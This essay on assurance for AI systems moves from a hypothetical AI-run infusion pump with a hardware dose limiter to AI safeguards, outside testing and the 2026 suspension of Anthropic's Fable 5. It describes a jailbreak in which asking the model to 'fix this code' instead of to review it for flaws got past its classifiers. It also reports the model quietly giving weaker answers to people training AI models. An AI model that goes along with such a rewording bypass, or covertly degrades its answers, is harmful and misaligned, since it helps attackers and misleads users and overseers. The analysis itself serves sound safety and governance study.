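- Assumptions: the limiter has the right setting and stops the motor within a second, the sensor reads at most 5% low, the motor can't exceed 100 ml an hour, and the patient gets the drug only through this motor.

The sensor is necessary because a machine may not do what its controller orders. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on AI agents running a chemical process, describes an interlock that orders a valve to open fully while a fault keeps the valve from releasing enough. Pumps have similar problems. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) reports that some tubing sets for Alaris pumps perform worse than their maker had disclosed, mostly at rates under 1 ml an hour, and that staff may not recognise the cause.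 A limiter that only counted the motor's turns could miss a fault like this.

The limiter also needs power. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) analyses a model of a painkiller pump that must give no drug after a power failure, because it can no longer track the dose. The modelled pump met this requirement when a nurse changed the settings or turned it off early, but not when someone unexpectedly unplugged it. The engineers can avoid this problem with a switch that stays closed only while the limiter has power, so a power failure stops the motor.

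The FDA (2014) recommends that manufacturers submit their evidence for an infusion pump as a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe for its intended use. In this example, the case would include evidence for each assumption, such as tests of the sensor at different temperatures and flow rates.

### Putting numbers on the risk

If the assumptions hold, the overdose can't happen. But parts break, so the hospital also needs to know how often the safeguards will fail. Suppose that the model proposes too high a rate once in 1,000 hours, that the software check misses one such proposal in 10,000, and that the limiter fails to act one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the risk of an overdose in any hour is:

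$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10 \text{ billion}}$$

A hospital that ran 1,000 of these pumps day and night would expect one overdose in about 1,100 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of the software check's failures have a cause that also defeats the limiter. For example, the technician who sets both ceilings might enter 100 instead of 10 each time. The risk becomes:

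$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \left(\frac{1}{100{,}000} + \frac{9}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{1}{100 \text{ million}}$$

The hospital would now expect an overdose about once every 11 years. Making the limiter more reliable would hardly help, but having a second technician set the limit from the doctor's original order would.

Different kinds of checks sometimes miss different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment with errors planted in the work of clinical AI agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%, close to the roughly 96% expected if they had failed independently.

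Like refusal rates, the hourly figures don't apply to an attack. An attacker who controls the model and the pump's main software can switch off the software check and send a dangerous rate at any time. That leaves only the limiter, which fails one time in 1,000. If those failures come from broken limiters, an attacker who takes over all 1,000 pumps should expect to find about one broken limiter.

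The hospital can reduce this risk by testing the limiters more often. Suppose each one breaks once in 500 years on average, and a technician tests it once a year. A broken limiter then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about one in 1,000 is broken at any moment. With daily tests, that falls to about one in 365,000, and the attacker would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding a broken one among 1,000 pumps. The test has to make the limiter stop the motor, with no patient connected. If staff relied on the pump's software to report whether the limiter worked, an attacker could fake the report.

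### What the guarantee leaves out

The pump could keep to the guarantee perfectly and still harm the patient in several ways:

- The bag contains the wrong drug, or the right drug at ten times the usual strength.
- The nurse connects the pump to the wrong patient.
- The model proposes too low a rate, or none at all, and leaves the patient in pain.
- The doctors set the wrong limit, such as an adult's ceiling for a child.

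Such errors may be much more common than wrong rates. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* reports that only 21 of 601 medication errors recorded in one neonatal unit (3.5%) involved a wrong infusion rate. The share of harm that a rate limit prevents could differ from 3.5%, because one large overdose can do more damage than many late doses, and staff don't report every error. The hospital still needs other safeguards, such as barcodes that match the bag to the patient.

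### Changing one feature at a time

The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can reach the pump. He could open the case and turn the limiter's switch to a higher setting. On some pumps, he could take out the tubing without tools and let the bag drain by gravity. The drug would then reach the patient without passing through the motor, so one of the assumptions would fail too. A clamp that closes when someone removes the tubing would prevent this, but he could still inject the drug by hand.

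If the patient depends on a drug such as noradrenaline, which keeps blood pressure up, the guarantee rules out too much drug, but too little could also kill. *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026), a report on the same Alaris tubing, warns that a pump may fail to infuse at all, which could be fatal for critically ill patients on drugs of this kind.

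These machines commonly stop when they have a fault. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a study of a syringe driver, lists a requirement that any critical error stop the infusion. A limit can also interrupt treatment by accident. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, typing a rate above the limit with two extra zeros in front could freeze the Ivenix pump and interrupt treatment. If the hospital's limiters each stopped the motor by mistake once in 10,000 hours, its 1,000 pumps would have 876 interruptions a year. Each could be an emergency if the pump were delivering noradrenaline, though most would be a nuisance with morphine.

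An attacker could also cause an interruption by ordering a rate that is too high, so that the limiter cuts the power. Instead of cutting the power, the limiter should hand over to a simple controller that has no network connection and runs the pump at a fixed safe rate. This prevents the attack, but the bag may still run out or the tubing may kink. The hospital therefore also needs a second pump ready and, as with a ventilator, a nurse nearby.

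If the model only advises a doctor, the limiter still caps any rate the doctor enters, but the assumption that the drug reaches the patient only through this pump no longer holds. The model might recommend a tablet, an injection or withholding treatment. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the records of 94 intensive care stays and compared the models' advice with the judgements of senior doctors who had seen each patient's full record, including what happened later.

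With one memory system, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's recommendations matched actions the doctors had marked as dangerous. The same setup suggested 53% of the actions the doctors wanted, as many as any system tested. A more cautious setup with another model made dangerous recommendations 8% of the time, but it suggested 24% of the right actions. A program matched the advice to the doctors' lists by similarity of meaning, so some matches may be wrong, and the study didn't test whether a doctor would have followed the advice. A doctor who followed it could give the drug with a syringe, which has no limiter.

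## What developers claim and what outsiders can check

A hospital can run its own tests on an infusion pump's limiter, but it can't check most of what a developer says about a language model, because the developer holds the weights, the classifiers and the test results. The table sorts assurances by who can check them, starting with those that outsiders have to take on trust.

| Assurance | Example | What an outsider can check |
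|---|---|---|
| **A stated intention** | Anthropic's list of requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block | What the company has promised |
| **The developer's own test** | Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier | Little, unless the company publishes the prompts and how it graded the answers |
| **An outsider's test** | FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four models | The method and the result, for the versions tested |
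| **A proof anyone can rerun** | The proof that the seL4 kernel does what its specification requires | Every step of the argument, but not its assumptions about the hardware |
| **A limit confirmed from afar** | A chip's attestation report | That the chip was running the approved software, if nobody has stolen its keys |

The order doesn't rank the systems by safety. A chip could produce a valid attestation report while running a poor classifier, and a developer may still keep a promise that nobody can check.

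### Promises, tests and proofs

Anthropic's list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The prohibited category includes sabotage of medical devices, so the classifiers should block a request asking Fable 5 how to take over an infusion pump. A hospital can use the list to help judge whether a particular answer was a mistake, but the list doesn't show how often mistakes happen. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change.

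Users may not notice when a safeguard affects their answers. At first, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic stopped this the day after the release, following complaints, and began openly sending such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Until then, an outside tester would have struggled to tell whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

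Even thorough tests by a developer can leave outsiders with little to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated attack system with several months of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the comparison. The system probably helps the company find weaknesses sooner, but outsiders can't tell whether it matched the bounty participants because it is a strong attacker or because they were weak ones.

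Anthropic has itself argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Much safety testing still takes place inside AI companies, according to the same November 2026 article.

Independent testers have started to publish comparisons. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often hidden instructions take over an agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but its *Introducing the AI Security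 Leaderboard* (2026) warns that such a result is "not a certificate of safety", because it covers only the attacks FAR.AI ran.

A tester who finds a weakness still depends on the developer to fix it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organization but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to act on them.

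Safeguards can also interfere with independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a classifier flagged a question meant for Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, testers could discover this only by searching a separate log. In the interface that most testers used, a flagged question got a refusal unless the tester had chosen to let Opus 4.8 answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy with Opus's answers included and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

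The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic keeps the data to study jailbreaks, which helps it repair safeguards, but the requirement also left the public without this independent result. Even a completed test may soon be out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

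An engineer can run the checker on a computer-checked proof herself, so she doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. She still has to confirm that her machine runs the code the proof covers. Attestation could confirm this for a distant machine. Together, the two methods suit small programs, such as a kernel or code that enforces a dose limit, but nobody has such a proof for a large language model's refusals.

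### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed, and the public saw very little of the evidence.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had by then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

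Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, soon found a narrower way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their unpublished paper, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

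A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use a repair request to locate flaws in someone else's software. A request to fix flaws and a request to find them differ by a few words and require much the same work, but the safeguards blocked only one of them.

On 11 June, Amazon raised the matter with senior officials. The two sides disagree about what followed. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (reported in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*). A source close to Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive,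 Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026)). Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that left most of the safeguards intact.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

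Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that it gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law with clear and transparent procedures. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter oversight of AI, also criticised the order and called for a statutory testing process.

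About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that other models could do the same work and that defenders needed it. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what defenders use these models for.

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier suggests she was wrong on the first point, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week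 government ban* reports that the classifier also rejects harmless programming requests more often, much as she had predicted.

### What stayed unpublished

Anyone with an account could confirm that Fable 5 had become unavailable and later returned. Once it was back, they could also ask it to fix faulty code and see whether a block notice appeared. Outsiders could not check most of the other facts in the dispute.

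Amazon's paper is the most important of these. In mid-June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic had given it to her to get her opinion. She describes the result as scripts that test repairs. Anthropic later added that, in one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may refer to the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works.

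The difference matters because the list Anthropic published in July puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Without the paper, an outsider can't tell which description fits better.

Anthropic also reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a strong argument that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. An outsider could easily check Anthropic's result with Amazon's prompts and code, but not without them.

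Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts its figure of over 99% is based on, or how varied they were. If most of them closely resembled "fix this code", the classifier could block nearly all of them and still miss a rewording that gets through every time. The company also reported the government researchers' favourable verdict on its safeguards, but not their results.

The government published even less of its reasoning. Financial Express cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same technique. The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company. The order looks far more reasonable if the suspicion was correct than if only Amazon had used the technique.

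### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, so that companies and governments could discuss jailbreaks in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer adds up the scores for the four criteria, which include how much the jailbreak helps an attacker and how easy it is to find, and the total sets a minimum level. The reviewer can raise the level, for instance if the developer can't fix the weakness quickly, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do with other tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

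Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a lot. A jailbreak that leads a model to do exactly the same thing today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would be CJS-0. To argue for a higher level, the government would have had to show that Fable 5 did something other models couldn't. Whether it did is a much clearer question than whether something counts as a "real" jailbreak, and an independent laboratory with the prompts could answer it.

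Because the scale scores a jailbreak against what is already available, one developer with weak safeguards can lower the scores of jailbreaks on other developers' models, even as the total danger to the public rises. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 for $24. Any help an attacker can get from Grok for $24 is effectively already available, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores low. The scale is useful for deciding which repair is most urgent, but a low score doesn't mean that the public is safe.

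The Frontier Model Forum's similar scale was still a draft in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then. Neither scale would help a hospital much with its pump. A jailbreak that makes a model propose a lethal drug rate could kill the patient even though it gives the attacker no new expertise, since anyone can name a rate that is too high.

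### Whether an imperfect safeguard is good enough

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks the episode was predictable. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he argues that a guardrail must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none has yet managed this. He made the same point with Katie Conrad in January 2024. He blames the technology rather than Anthropic, writing that "next-token predictors" aren't built for safety. He believes society must either restrict language models until something better exists or live with the consequences.

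The events of June fit his description well. Security workers joked about how strict Fable 5's safeguards were on the day it was released, but a three-word request got past the safeguards. Moussouris complained again in July, this time about "trigger-happy guardrails" on AI models in general that stop defenders from finding flaws while the flaws remain.

Anthropic agrees with Marcus that perfect resistance is probably impossible, so it combines several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. The company tries to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, accepts that narrow ones will exist, and monitors usage so it can stop successful attacks quickly. It says this approach reduces Fable 5's risks to about the level of models already on the market.

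This argument is a reasonable reply to the claim that a safeguard is worthless unless it is perfect. A lock that takes a day to pick is useful if a guard checks it every hour. But its strength depends on how quickly the monitoring catches an attack, how much the attacker has obtained by then, and whether one technique can defeat several safeguards at once. Anthropic is in the best position to measure these, and outsiders mostly have to accept its judgement.

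Marcus also leaves out enforced limits when he presents the choice as restricting the models or living with the consequences. With an enforced limit, a hospital can keep its language model but prevent it from exceeding a maximum dose. The choice he presents is more realistic for dangerous information, which no device limit can contain.

### Limits on military use

Before the export controls, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government over limits the company wanted to keep. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Senior officials had clashed with the company's leadership over issues including the use of its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

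A supplier and an army can put such a limit in the contract, in the model or in the way they deploy the model. A contract can state the limit precisely, and a court may be able to enforce it. But a contract doesn't stop software from running, so someone has to discover a breach before a court can enforce the limit. If the work is secret, the supplier may never learn of a breach, and the public may not be able to read the contract.

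Developers put a limit in the model by training it to refuse. The army and the supplier can both test this, but the tests only measure how often the model refuses and can't guarantee that it always will. Surveillance is particularly difficult to limit this way because a user can divide it into ordinary tasks, such as sorting names or matching addresses. The model also can't reliably determine whose records it is reading or whether a judge has approved the search.

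A limit in the deployment controls what the model can reach. If the model has no connection to a weapon, it can't fire that weapon, and an inspector with access to the system can confirm that there is no connection. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the supplier can also see how much the army uses it and perhaps for what. If the army runs its own copy, it can remove the limit unless the supplier controls some part of the system.

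Deployment is therefore the best place to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. It works less well for a ban on surveillance, because the same database may serve both lawful and unlawful searches. In either case, the public would need an independent inspector allowed to report the findings.

### Safety cases, examiners and audits

Outsiders who can't repeat a developer's tests can at least examine its reasoning if the developer publishes a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, has much the same form. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The part of the report on misalignment supports its conclusion with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

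An outsider who doubts one of the claims can ask for the evidence behind it and work out what would follow if it were false. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its own argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. But the claims are much vaguer than an engineer would accept for a weapon or an aircraft. One claim is that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from a severe hidden misalignment, whereas designers of nuclear weapons must meet a limit of one in a million per accident. The report includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

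An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see much more than a reader of its reports can, including failed tests and unreleased models. Amodei proposed such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a compulsory version modelled on the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards required for each, and independent examiners inside the companies would check that they were in place. The proposal compares the examiners to Pentagon staff who inspect production in weapons factories as it happens.

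The public would still see only what the evaluators could publish. Evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if the company chooses them and can end their access. Under the compulsory version, the company would find it harder to remove a critical examiner, but the government could still keep the findings secret.

Under an executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give government officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards for these reviews are confidential. Neither side has to publish the results or say whether a review took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but a hospital can't tell from that how the model performed.

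After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government more early access to its models and safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards to test. This should help officials avoid another argument based on verbal evidence. But most of the information would go to officials, so a hospital or an independent researcher would have to wait for Anthropic or the government to release it.

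On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful if the procedures are good. If only the board reads the auditor's findings, outsiders will know that an audit took place but not what it found.

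State law can at least make some duties compulsory. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration alone doesn't show whether a developer's safeguards work. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for consistent transparency rules and stronger public institutions that could test models before release and support independent assessments. A hospital would benefit most if those institutions had to publish which version they tested, what attacks they tried and how many succeeded.
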